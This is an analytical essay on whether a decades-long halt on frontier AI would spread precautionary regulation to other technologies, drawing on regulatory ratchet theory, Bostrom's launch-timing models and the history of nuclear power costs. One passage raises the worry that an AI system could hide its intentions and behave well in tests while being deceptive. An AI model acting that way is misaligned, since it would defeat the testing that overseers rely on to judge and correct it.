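# Would a long halt on AI spread precautionary regulation to other technologies?

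## The argument that a long AI halt would make society cautious about all technology

A long AI halt is a legal stop, lasting decades or with no fixed end, to the development of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the highest level of capability at a given time. People who propose a halt mostly fear that such systems could escape human control. Critics argue, among other objections, that spending decades forbidding one technology as too dangerous would make regulators and voters habitually cautious about other inventions, slowing innovation across the economy. They cite as precedents the rising cost of nuclear power and the decline since the 1970s in technological dynamism, the rate at which an economy produces and adopts new technologies.

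The argument has four steps:

1. The halt lasts.
2. Its rules tighten over time.
3. The rules, the institutions that enforce them or the attitudes behind them spread beyond frontier AI.
4. Innovation falls broadly as a result.

Each step can fail. A halt might end on schedule, or it might last forty years under its original rules. The rules might grow stricter but still apply only to frontier AI, or they might spread a little to other technologies without affecting growth. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, provided that the earlier ones came true, should give all four together about 24 per cent. The second step, that the rules grow stricter, matters least because a halt could set an example for other fields without becoming stricter itself.

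### Precaution and the three kinds of spread

The precautionary principle is the rule that possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proven the harm. In its weak form, it only allows a government to act on incomplete evidence, and the government must still weigh the restriction's downsides. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) take a position close to this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that requiring too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks.

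The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must first show that the technology is safe. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which supplies much of the case against a long halt, Barnett (2023) doubts that AI companies could meet this standard within decades, because he knows of no method that would prove a new system safe. One supporter of a moratorium accepted this consequence in an online reply to him and asked for permanent restrictions on any system that is not “pretty rigorously provably safe”.

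Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, people may develop and sell a new technology until someone shows that it causes harm. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole (2023) apply this default to AI in *Stop the AI Pause*, asking governments to rely on existing law and to devise new tools in response to actual problems rather than anticipated ones. Similarly, Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the burden of proof is on whoever wants a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies.

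How far an AI halt could spread precaution to other technologies depends partly on the form of precaution behind it. Officials who have accepted that AI firms must prove safety could apply the same standard to the next invention. But if they accepted the halt only because the evidence about AI was alarming enough, they will want to see evidence about the next invention before restricting it.

The word "spread" covers three different things, and arguments about a halt often slide between them.

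- **Spread to other AI.** A hospital's scan-reading software comes to need a licence that legislators designed for frontier models.
- **Spread to linked technologies.** Rules for the specialised chips in AI data centres come to cover the graphics cards in home computers.
- **Spread to unrelated technologies.** A health regulator asks the maker of a gene therapy for the kind of proof that the AI law made familiar.

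A long AI halt would make society cautious about technology in general only if precautionary regulation spread to technologies unrelated to AI. Regulation that spread only to technologies linked to AI could still be very expensive, because nearly every industry depends on computing, even if attitudes to unrelated technologies such as gene therapy did not change.

### Who asserts which step

The claim that a halt could become permanent has the most defenders. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that delay it by more than ten years, compared with a world without them, and have no fixed, predictable end. By advanced AI he means systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than 25 dollars an hour. He sees three ways this could happen. Legislatures could pass an open-ended ban, as many countries have for human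 cloning. Governments could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became a phase-out. Or regulators could keep development nominally legal but set conditions that amount to a ban.

The estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it, and its wide range reflects that. It gives the chance that such restrictions come about at all, by any route, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a pause, once begun, would never end. Barnett's own examples give mixed evidence on whether pauses end. The voluntary moratorium on recombinant-DNA research in 1974 ended quickly, while the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963.

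Others argue that a halt could become permanent for different reasons. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), argues that committees with the power to wait until a change seems good have typically "just blocked change indefinitely", and that where a blocked change did resume, outside forces were the cause. If he is right about the outside forces, a worldwide halt would be harder to end than a regional one, because no country would be outside it. The pseudonymous wolajacy, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), argues that AI progress depends on investment and investment depends on momentum, so investors might not come back after a pause even if the law allowed it. The researcher Katja Grace finds the worry about permanence close to crazy. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire refusing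 water for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its defenders believe, she thinks, people will not forget about it.

The second step, tightening, gets less separate attention. Barnett bases it on American nuclear power, where he thinks agencies could add restrictions without an obvious limit. This pattern, in which rules tighten easily but rarely loosen, is called the regulatory ratchet. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander expects AI regulators to be overcautious, judging by the record of American drug approval and San Francisco housing. His cases show how strict regulation can be, but they only partly show that it became stricter year by year. He also sees in them a possible argument for regulating AI. Such regulation usually prevents the bad outcome, along with many good ones, and he says someone who fears that AI will destroy the world might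 accept that tradeoff.

The most explicit statement of the third step is in another of Hanson's posts, *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026). He estimates that the cost of having an AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years (range: threefold to thirtyfold). A rule that applies to AI of a given power would therefore have to cover more firms and countries every year, and eventually ordinary chips as well as specialised ones. Hanson also argues that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that agencies have often widened their scope even when technology and public opinion had not changed. He concludes that an AI agency might come to cover “most computer software and hardware”.

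In the post, Hanson describes regulation spreading to other AI and to linked technologies, but he makes no claim about unrelated ones. Most of his mechanism doesn't require anyone's attitudes to change. The regulator restricts more because what it has to catch keeps getting cheaper. A reader could accept his whole argument and still doubt that an AI halt would delay a new vaccine.

Barnett makes a broader claim about culture, but it mainly concerns the effects of a police state. He thinks a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, because advanced AI will become cheap to train, and that such a state would do lasting damage to institutions and habits of mind. As evidence, he cites Germany, where East and West differed little in political culture before the Iron Curtain divided them, yet easterners remain substantially more likely to vote for socialist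 politicians long after reunification. He expects distrust, corruption and a totalitarian culture to persist after a halt. He comes close to describing general caution about technology only once, when he imagines a world regime that survives for centuries and whose people come to see stasis as natural and desirable. He says he does not find that scenario particularly plausible.

The German comparison supports the idea that attitudes can outlive the institutions that formed them, but it lends little support to the rest of the claim. The East German state reached into most of public life for forty years, and a ban on large training runs would have to become similarly pervasive for the comparison to hold. Alexander calls worry about world dictatorship silly. He argues that global treaties fail because states do not sign them or because they are ineffective, not because they lead to dictatorship.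 He predicts that people who dislike AI enough to ban it would stop supporting the ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. If so, the halt would collapse before it could change people's attitudes. Belrose thinks an effective global pause is unlikely, and also that the machinery to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and three of them bear on the argument here. A pause could cause a recession and general pessimism, leading people to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of resources. Badly designed rules could add bureaucracy and slow useful applications without reducing the real danger, which would extend regulation to other AI. And a brief moratorium could become a de facto permanent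 ban. The pessimism in the first case would come from lost income rather than from a lesson about caution, so a halt that did little economic harm would not cause it. Bostrom calls the dangers on his list "many and quite plausible" but does not assign probabilities to them.

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, bases his argument on innovation culture, roughly whether a country's laws and attitudes favour trial and error or prior permission. In 2023 he endorsed an editorial in which Bloomberg's editors predicted that an AI pause would probably grow into a more general opposition to progress, and warned of stagnation. Their prediction includes both spread to unrelated technologies and a broad fall in innovation, but they offered little evidence for it. They cited the history of innovation as trial and error, and America's lead in digital technology, which it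 won without restrictive rules in advance. Both points support permissionless innovation as a policy, but neither is an example of one restriction leading to another in an unrelated field.

Some pause advocates count on precedent, at least within AI. In June 2026 the US government blocked Claude Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira thought the reasons for the decision were poor but welcomed it because it proved that a government could stop an AI model. A critic can fairly quote this as a sign that one restriction makes the next easier to imagine, though Shapira's point concerns only restrictions on AI.

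### The loss of AI's own benefits

A separate objection, often raised alongside this one, is that a halt would deprive people of the benefits of more advanced AI. That loss would occur even if the halt affected no other technology and ended on time, but it is easy to count under both objections. In their article, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole argue mainly from these lost benefits. They describe cheaper energy and early detection of strokes and cancers, and do not predict that caution would spread to other fields.

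Bostrom puts the objection in mathematical form. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that with it, medicine could raise the figure to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years, and Bostrom counts only people now alive. The calculation does not depend on how regulators treat other technologies.

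Alexander's forecast also concerns the lost benefits of AI, although it sounds like the argument about caution. He thinks that without AI, humanity will more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, through engineered pathogens or some mixture of stagnation and failing institutions. He expects these troubles to come from causes other than a halt, and hopes AI will arrive in time to interrupt them. So if growth disappoints during a halt, the growth AI would have added counts as a lost benefit, and only an additional slowdown in other fields is evidence for the fourth step.

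### Advocates who want everything else to go faster

Many people who want to restrain AI are enthusiastic about technology in general. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has worked on AI risk, writes in *We're not ready* (2023) that he strongly tends to think scientific and technological progress is good and worries about it are overblown, but that AI is “a big exception” because it could transform the world with unprecedented speed. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have long taken AI risk seriously, and Barnett concedes that most of those he knows favour innovation and looser controls on nuclear energy. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the strictest of the proposed halts, suggest using the time to create genetically engineered geniuses who would help the world through the transition.

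This answers the charge that advocates of a halt are cautious by temperament, but it does less to show what a halt would do, because they would not be the only people running it. Barnett warns that people who fear for their jobs, or who simply prefer things as they are, could take over a pause and keep it going. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt on practical grounds is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI.

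### The halts on offer by late 2026

The argument's four steps apply much more to some proposals than to others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, and a delay of a few months could count as exercising it. At the mild end, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company, which involves no law. The company would stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if the pause did not lead others to follow. Bostrom regards a pause by a leading developer as self-limiting because it expires when a competitor catches up, so hardly any of the argument beyond its first step applies to such a pause.

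Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. According to The Irish Times, in *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), he proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, allowing leading developers to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate democratic and authoritarian governments. Alexander, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, sketches an agreement between the United States and China in which crossing a red line would start a pause and meeting green lines would end it. The advocate in his imaginary dialogue admits that such a scheme could slide into “a more extremist Luddite approach”, but replies that negotiators could make this less likely. Existing chatbots would keep running during the pause. 80,000 Hours likewise writes, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), that a slowdown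 would stop the development of more powerful models but leave today's in use.

Firmer proposals followed. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, describes this pause as "hardwired". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and would instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In November, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and his fellow panellist Max Hodak said that a training ban would mean “an exhaustive surveillance state”, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. The ten-year pause is meant to end, so a critic must show that governments would extend it. The plan also deliberately restricts a linked technology, chips, from the first day. That is a drawback of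 the plan, but it is not evidence that restrictions spread beyond what was intended.

The same holds for a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon newsletter article that opposes a pause, quotes the two as wanting to prevent mass unemployment as well as catastrophe. Barnett feared this mixture of motives because a government that addressed the safety concern would still face the concern about jobs.

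The most extensive proposal is the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares put forward in 2025. It would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no time limit. Bostrom thinks that an international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. Critics of such a treaty don't need to explain how a halt would last or extend to chips and software, since its terms already provide for both. They would still have to show that its effects would extend to medicine, energy and other fields.

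## Why restrictions tighten more easily than they loosen

People who expect a long AI halt to become stricter think that governments tighten rules more readily than they loosen them. A frightening event makes many people demand a new rule at once. Removing the rule later takes a campaign, and by then some people's jobs or incomes depend on keeping it. If governments loosened rules as readily as they tightened them, a halt could last for decades without becoming any stricter.

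### How crises enlarge government

The best-known account of this process is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs tried to explain why American government grew so much in the twentieth century. During a war or a depression, he argued, people want the government to act immediately. Few of them know enough to judge its plans, and hardly anyone wants a long debate, so officials have more freedom than usual. Officials also have a reason to prefer commands to spending, because a government that drafts soldiers or fixes prices doesn't have to raise the full cost in taxes, and citizens are less likely to notice how much they are giving up. After the crisis the government shrinks, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis.

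In *The Ratchet effect*, Higgs attributes this incomplete retreat partly to political and legal inertia, and partly to the people who run or benefit from the agencies that the crisis created. He thinks changes in institutions and beliefs matter more than changes in spending. His History News Network post *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) gives the example of Americans who served in government during the Second World War, many of them under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They went back to their law firms and universities with contacts and attitudes from the war, and influenced American foreign and defence policy for decades.

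The staff of an agency that enforced an AI halt might likewise carry its habits into later jobs. But Stimson's colleagues were influential in the same field they had worked in during the war. Their careers are better evidence that attitudes formed in a crisis last than that those attitudes spread to unrelated fields.

Economists disagree about how much crises explain the growth of government. Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden built a large government although it stayed out of both world wars. Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2014) that the Swedish figures still show the effects of crises, because the trend changed in the 1930s and the growth was only partly reversed after 1945. Both could be right, because a crisis can speed up growth that would have happened eventually. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025), which introduces a set of articles building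 on Higgs's theory, points out that the theory allows for causes other than crises.

Hall and Yonk's statistics on the growth of American government are less clear than they look. The Federal Register, the official daily record of rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023, but its page count is a poor measure of strictness because agencies also publish there when they repeal rules. Federal employment grew more slowly than the population between 1950 and 2024, from 1.9 million to 3 million, while state governments have increased their staff nearly fivefold since 1955.

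More government doesn't always mean more restriction. Two of the articles that Hall and Yonk introduce cover the atomic bomb and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. In both cases, a crisis led the government to take on a lasting new role in speeding up a technology. An AI crisis could therefore produce a large government AI programme as easily as a halt.

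### Who defends a rule once it exists

A rule can become hard to remove even if no emergency produced it. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee, 2019) starts from the incentives of regulators, who gain little if a rule works and lose little if it does harm. The harm is usually spread across many people, each of whom loses too little to make a campaign worthwhile, and most never learn that the rule caused their loss.

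The people who gain from a rule are easier to organise. Lee lists those who receive a benefit under the rule, the lawyers who help them claim it, and the businesses that profit from supplying it. American grocers, for instance, lobby against reforms that would reduce the number of people on food stamps. Regulators also defend the rule because they wrote it. If the rule causes a new problem, people who don't know the cause ask for another rule to fix it. Lee therefore expects that in politics "more regulation is likely to defeat repeal".

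Lee's examples come from American health care. During the Second World War the government capped wages but not insurance, so employers who were short of workers offered health insurance instead of higher pay, and the government exempted it from income tax. Lee imagines an employee who earns $50,000 and pays 20 per cent in tax. If he buys a $3,000 policy himself, he has $37,000 left. If his employer buys it and cuts his pay to $47,000, he has $37,600 left, and the extra $600 gives him a reason to defend the exemption. Congress wrote the exemption into the tax code in 1954. But people lost this insurance when they left their jobs, which helped the advocates of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

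The example shows how a temporary measure can gain lasting supporters, but the surviving measure was a tax break. The government repealed the wage caps, which were the actual restriction. Lee also chose cases in which regulation grew, so they can't show how often it grows.

A long AI halt would create its own supporters. Inspectors and auditors would earn their living from it, companies that sell existing models would face no competition from better ones, and some workers would keep jobs they might otherwise have lost. But at least at first, the losers would be AI developers, chip makers and their investors, who are few and rich and know what they would lose, unlike the scattered losers in Lee's account.

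Their opposition might not last. After twenty years, many of these companies would have closed or moved into other businesses, and the investors might not come back, as wolajacy argued. The remaining losers would be people such as patients whose illness a more capable AI might have helped cure. They would be scattered and mostly unaware of what they had lost, as Lee describes. If so, a halt would be harder to repeal after its first years.

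### The asymmetry of blame

When a regulator approves a harmful product, journalists can find the victims and ask who let it through, but people who would have benefited from a product the regulator refused usually never hear of it. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse too often.

Suppose a new product will do either a certain amount of good or an equal amount of harm. Someone who counts both equally will approve it if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. An official who takes the full blame for the harm, but gets credit for only a tenth of the good, will approve it only if the chance of harm is below about 9 per cent. The two can reach different decisions even if both are careful and honest and agree completely about the evidence.

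American drug law shows that legislators face similar pressure. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Most of them were born outside the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used existing law to keep the drug off the market. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. That requirement, which remains in force, may have been a good one, but thalidomide was a disaster because it was unsafe, not because it was ineffective.

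Regulators get blamed for refusals when the people harmed know what they have been denied. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS protested that the FDA was too slow to approve treatments, and in 1992 the agency created a faster approval route for drugs against serious illnesses. Those protesters could name the drugs they wanted, but people who lost out through an AI halt would find it harder to put the same kind of pressure on a government, because they could not name a treatment that nobody had discovered.

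### How often rules loosen

Suppose that each year a rule becomes one step stricter with probability *p* and one step looser with probability *q*. The expected change over *T* years is *T*(*p* − *q*) steps. If *p* is 0.20, *q* is 0.05 and the halt lasts 30 years, the rule becomes 4.5 steps stricter on average. If *p* and *q* are equal, the expected change is zero. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability for an AI halt. Both sides of the debate accept that rules often tighten after an accident, so they mainly disagree about *q*.

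The model also shows why a few striking cases are weak evidence of a ratchet. If *p* and *q* are both 0.20, there is no ratchet, but chance alone will still make about one rule in six at least four steps stricter after 30 years, and about as many at least four steps looser. The rules for American nuclear power became much stricter over several decades, but critics of a halt can't establish a general ratchet from such cases unless they also count the rules that loosened.

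The value of *q* is also unlikely to stay the same for 30 years. Lee's account implies that it falls as the people who depend on a rule get organised. It could instead rise if the rule's costs become more obvious. If *q* rose from 0.05 to 0.20 halfway through the 30 years, the expected change would be 2.25 steps rather than 4.5.

Hanson argued that if disasters make rules stricter and quiet periods never make them looser, a government might as well adopt the strictest rules immediately, because it will end up with them anyway. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts the logic but disputes the premise that rules never loosen, because special interests work to weaken them and an administration can stop enforcing a rule without changing its text.

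The blog's example is finance, and the history supports it fairly well. In 1999 Congress repealed much of the separation between commercial and investment banking that it had imposed during the Depression. It tightened banking law again in 2010, after the financial crisis, and in 2018 it freed many medium-sized banks from the strictest of the 2010 requirements. Banks are rich and well organised, as AI companies would be at the start of a halt.

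Legal procedure slows change in both directions. *Sticky Regulations* (Nielson, 2017) describes a common complaint about American agencies, that the steps meant to involve the public and check that a rule is worth its costs can delay or prevent action. An agency generally must follow the same steps to repeal a rule. These procedures therefore lower both *p* and *q*, and would tend to keep a halt in place without making it stricter.

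Statistical studies give the ratchet some support. Higgs predicted that wars permanently enlarge government. An opposing prediction is that wars break up interest groups and so make it easier to liberalize markets. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, tested both predictions on all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently extended the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

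*Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) covers economic crises in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Government size and regulation grew more when the left was in power. Some crisis policies tended to become permanent whatever the ideology of later governments. Governments could reverse these policies, but on average they did not clearly do so.

The evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic is weaker. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The paper calls this a ratchet, but the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so the figures don't show whether states later lifted the restrictions.

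Together, these studies make it reasonable to believe that *q* is often smaller than *p* after a national crisis. They don't show how much smaller it is for a particular technology, because wars and recessions affect regulation across the economy and bring many other changes.

### Why an AI halt could be especially hard to lift

A complete ban on training frontier models could hardly be made stricter about frontier training itself. It could tighten only through harsher enforcement or by covering smaller models and more kinds of chip, and that wider coverage would count as regulation spreading to other AI or to linked technologies. Whether anyone would ever lift such a ban matters more than whether it would tighten. Three features of AI could make lifting it less likely.

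One reason is the standard of proof. Barnett doubts that companies could soon prove their systems safe, so he expects governments to extend by default any temporary moratorium that demands such proof. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. Good behaviour in tests would not settle that fear, because a deceptive system would behave well in tests too. The only way out Barnett mentions is an extraordinary advance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

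This is a good objection to a halt that ends only on strict proof. It is weaker against one that ends when the estimated risk falls below a stated level. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on that basis, without proof that nothing can go wrong. Legislators could also lower a standard that turned out to be impossible to meet, although the asymmetry of blame gives them a reason not to. Bostrom thinks that a rule allowing development once it met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that governments could struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

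Another obstacle to ending a halt is fear of what would follow. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, developers could suddenly train systems far more capable than any before once it ended. Barnett expects that a society that foresaw this jump might keep extending the halt, and that each extension would make the jump larger.

By his figures, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and one estimate for image-recognition systems found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If both trends continued through a ten-year halt, computation would become 10 to 32 times cheaper, and developers would need about a ten-thousandth as much of it for the same result. Few trends continue so smoothly, and research would probably slow if nobody could train large models. But even a small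 part of that improvement would make ending the halt look dangerous.

Governments could prevent much of the jump by also restricting chip development and research into algorithms. This broader halt would be less frightening to end than a narrow one, and so easier to lift, but it would restrict linked technologies from the start and do more damage to other fields while it lasted. Raising the permitted amount of computation in small steps would avoid some of the problem, though Barnett counts a very slow lifting as one way a halt could drag on.

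The third obstacle is the temptation to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer's hesitation at the edge of cold water after deciding to go in. Ordinary impatience would explain this hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute. Leaders who had set a date for launching superintelligence could likewise decide "not today" each time the date came.

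Bostrom adds that this could happen even if every individual were consistent. Most people in power are neither very old nor very ill, so they may prefer to wait some decades for safer AI. By then, other people of the same age and health will be in power, with their own reasons to wait.

Bostrom's simplest model suggests that the replacement of one generation by the next wouldn't be enough to cause endless delay. In that model people care only about their own expected years of life. From his formula for the best launch date, it follows that they should launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to

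(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, his figures of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁ give a cut-off of about 19 per cent. If the danger started at 50 per cent, it would fall to the cut-off in a little over nine years.

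New leaders with the same life expectancy would have the same cut-off, so they would have no reason to postpone the launch again once the danger had fallen below it. If medical advances left them with 60 years to live instead of 40, the cut-off would fall to about 13 per cent, which would take another three or four years to reach. Endless delay would require another cause, such as the swimmer's hesitation or leaders who care so much about future generations that they accept almost no risk.

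Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, because a country that kept waiting would risk losing its lead. He is more concerned about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over when the delay ends. Rivalry between states, which advocates of a halt usually see as the main obstacle to one, would therefore also help keep a halt from becoming permanent.

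### Whether a disaster would lead to worse rules

Defenders of a halt can object that the comparison so far assumes AI development would otherwise go on without trouble. If AI caused a disaster, frightened governments might rush to restrict much more than frontier AI. Higgs's account of emergencies supports this objection, since it predicts that people in a crisis will accept sweeping measures with little debate. A government that planned a halt in advance would have time to decide what to exempt.

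The reply depends on how much a halt would reduce the chance of a disaster. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a halt lowered the chance from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. It would then reduce restriction overall only if the rules that followed a disaster were more than five times as restrictive as the halt and its side effects. If it lowered the chance by only 5 percentage points, those rules would have to be more than 20 times as restrictive. A person who thinks an AI disaster unlikely, or doubts that a halt would prevent one, should therefore not find the reply convincing.

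Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium is a partial test. A 2002 law already required the country's reactors to close gradually, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government allowed them to run an average of twelve years longer. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension for three months and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

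Barnett correctly cites this as a temporary moratorium that became permanent. But Germany had decided to give up nuclear power nine years before the accident, and many voters and politicians still wanted to. The moratorium restored an old policy after a short interruption. It would be a closer precedent for a temporary AI halt if most Germans had supported nuclear power until the three-month pause turned them against it.

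The case gives more support to the idea that disasters produce crude rules. After a tsunami flooded a nuclear plant in Japan and caused an accident, Germany closed all its reactors, including those far from any coast. But the law applied only to nuclear power, not to other technologies. France, Britain and the United States kept running their reactors after the same accident, so a country's response to a disaster depends heavily on what its people already thought.

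If an AI disaster took the form of a cyberattack, ordinary software would be a closer comparison. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large share of the world's websites used. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and disabled the computers of large companies in many countries. The United States did not respond to either by requiring developers to get approval before releasing software. Serious, well-publicised failures can therefore leave permissionless innovation in place, at least when the damage is mainly financial.

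An AI accident that killed many people could have a very different effect, and might itself bring about a halt. Governments writing rules in the weeks afterward would act with the haste that Higgs describes, amid the public hostility to AI that Bostrom thinks most likely to make a moratorium permanent. Anyone worried about the ratchet therefore has a reason to want the terms of any halt, including the conditions for ending it, worked out before an accident.

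## What made nuclear power expensive

Regulation explains less of the rise in American nuclear power's costs than some writers on an AI halt imply. Barnett and other critics of a long halt cite nuclear power as a technology that regulation stopped. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a halt would be bearable but agrees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tightened its rules until new plants became uneconomical. The rules did tighten, and costs rose enormously, but interest rates, the demand for electricity and the management of building sites changed in the same years.

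### American costs from the 1960s to Vogtle

Engineers usually compare plants by their overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and so incurred no interest. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that inflation-adjusted overnight costs in the United States rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $15,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to Liu's Harvard talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*.

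Commonwealth Edison, which supplied Chicago, provides an example of the rise in costs. The figures below come from the physicist Bernard Cohen's *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), a chapter that became a standard source for the idea of a nuclear ratchet. The last column adjusts his figures for inflation using the consumer price index for the years of completion. The adjustment is rough because the company spent much of the money years earlier.

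| Plant | Completed | Cost per kilowatt at the time | In 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 1970–71 | $146 | about $950 |
| Quad Cities | 1973 | $164 | about $950 |
| Zion | 1973–74 | $280 | about $1,550 |
| LaSalle | 1982–84 | $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Byron and Braidwood | 1985–87 | $1,880 | about $4,400 |

The first two prices are misleadingly low. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse tried to create a market by selling complete reactors at guaranteed "turnkey" prices, and General Electric sold Dresden and Quad Cities this way. According to the free-market institute AIER (2026), other utilities then rushed to order reactors, until the manufacturers ended the offer because of their losses and the risk passed to the plants' owners and their customers. Part of the later increase therefore came from the end of a discount. By the mid-1980s, Commonwealth Edison's real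 costs had risen more than fourfold from Dresden's level and nearly tripled from Zion's.

Other estimates also depend on where they start. In *Dismal Science Meets Nuclear Power*, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff put the growth in costs at sixfold over about fifteen years and attributed it to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors as well as to closer regulation. Every estimate shows a very large increase, but anyone who quotes the tenfold figure as the effect of regulation is also counting the turnkey discount.

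### Learning in reverse

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as producers gain experience. Economists often describe this with a learning curve:

*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) · *n*^(−*b*)

Here *C*(1) is the cost of the first unit, *C*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total output doubles, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). If cost rises, *b* and the learning rate are negative. A learning rate of −20 per cent means that cost rises 20 per cent with each doubling. Output doubles three times between the first unit and the eighth, so the eighth costs 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, times as much as the first.

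American nuclear plants became more expensive as more were built. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115 per cent from 107 plants, which means that the cost of a plant was multiplied by 2.15 each time total capacity doubled. At that rate, three doublings would raise the cost almost tenfold. One set of industry guidelines assumed that costs would instead fall by 6 per cent with each doubling, or 17 per cent after three.

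Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard designs that American companies built most, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Looking at each design separately matters because companies kept switching to bigger and more complicated models, so an average across all reactors could hide savings from experience within a design.

A learning curve can't explain why costs rose. Total capacity grew over time, so anything that raised costs during the 1970s looks like an effect of experience. Builders probably did not become less competent with practice. The conditions they worked under changed, and regulation is the obvious candidate.

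### How new rules raised the cost of a plant

American rules limit the radiation dose that a plant may give people to 50 millisieverts a year for a worker and 1 for a member of the public. The average American receives about 3 a year from natural sources. Operators must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the limits.

Critics object that ALARA has no natural stopping point. They argue that if reactors became cheaper, the regulator could reasonably ask companies to spend the savings on more shielding and better filters, for smaller and smaller reductions in dose. But the NRC's definition requires it to consider cost, and a 1975 rule on reactor design valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is equivalent to one person receiving 10 millisieverts. A company did not have to install a filter that cost more than $1,000 for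 each person-rem it prevented, provided the plant met the rule's other limits.

ALARA may also get more attention than it deserves. Most of the expense Cohen describes came from extra safety equipment, earthquake analysis and quality checks. Regulators wanted these measures mainly to prevent accidents, and the measures would have cost nearly as much if nobody had worried about the small radiation doses from normal operation.

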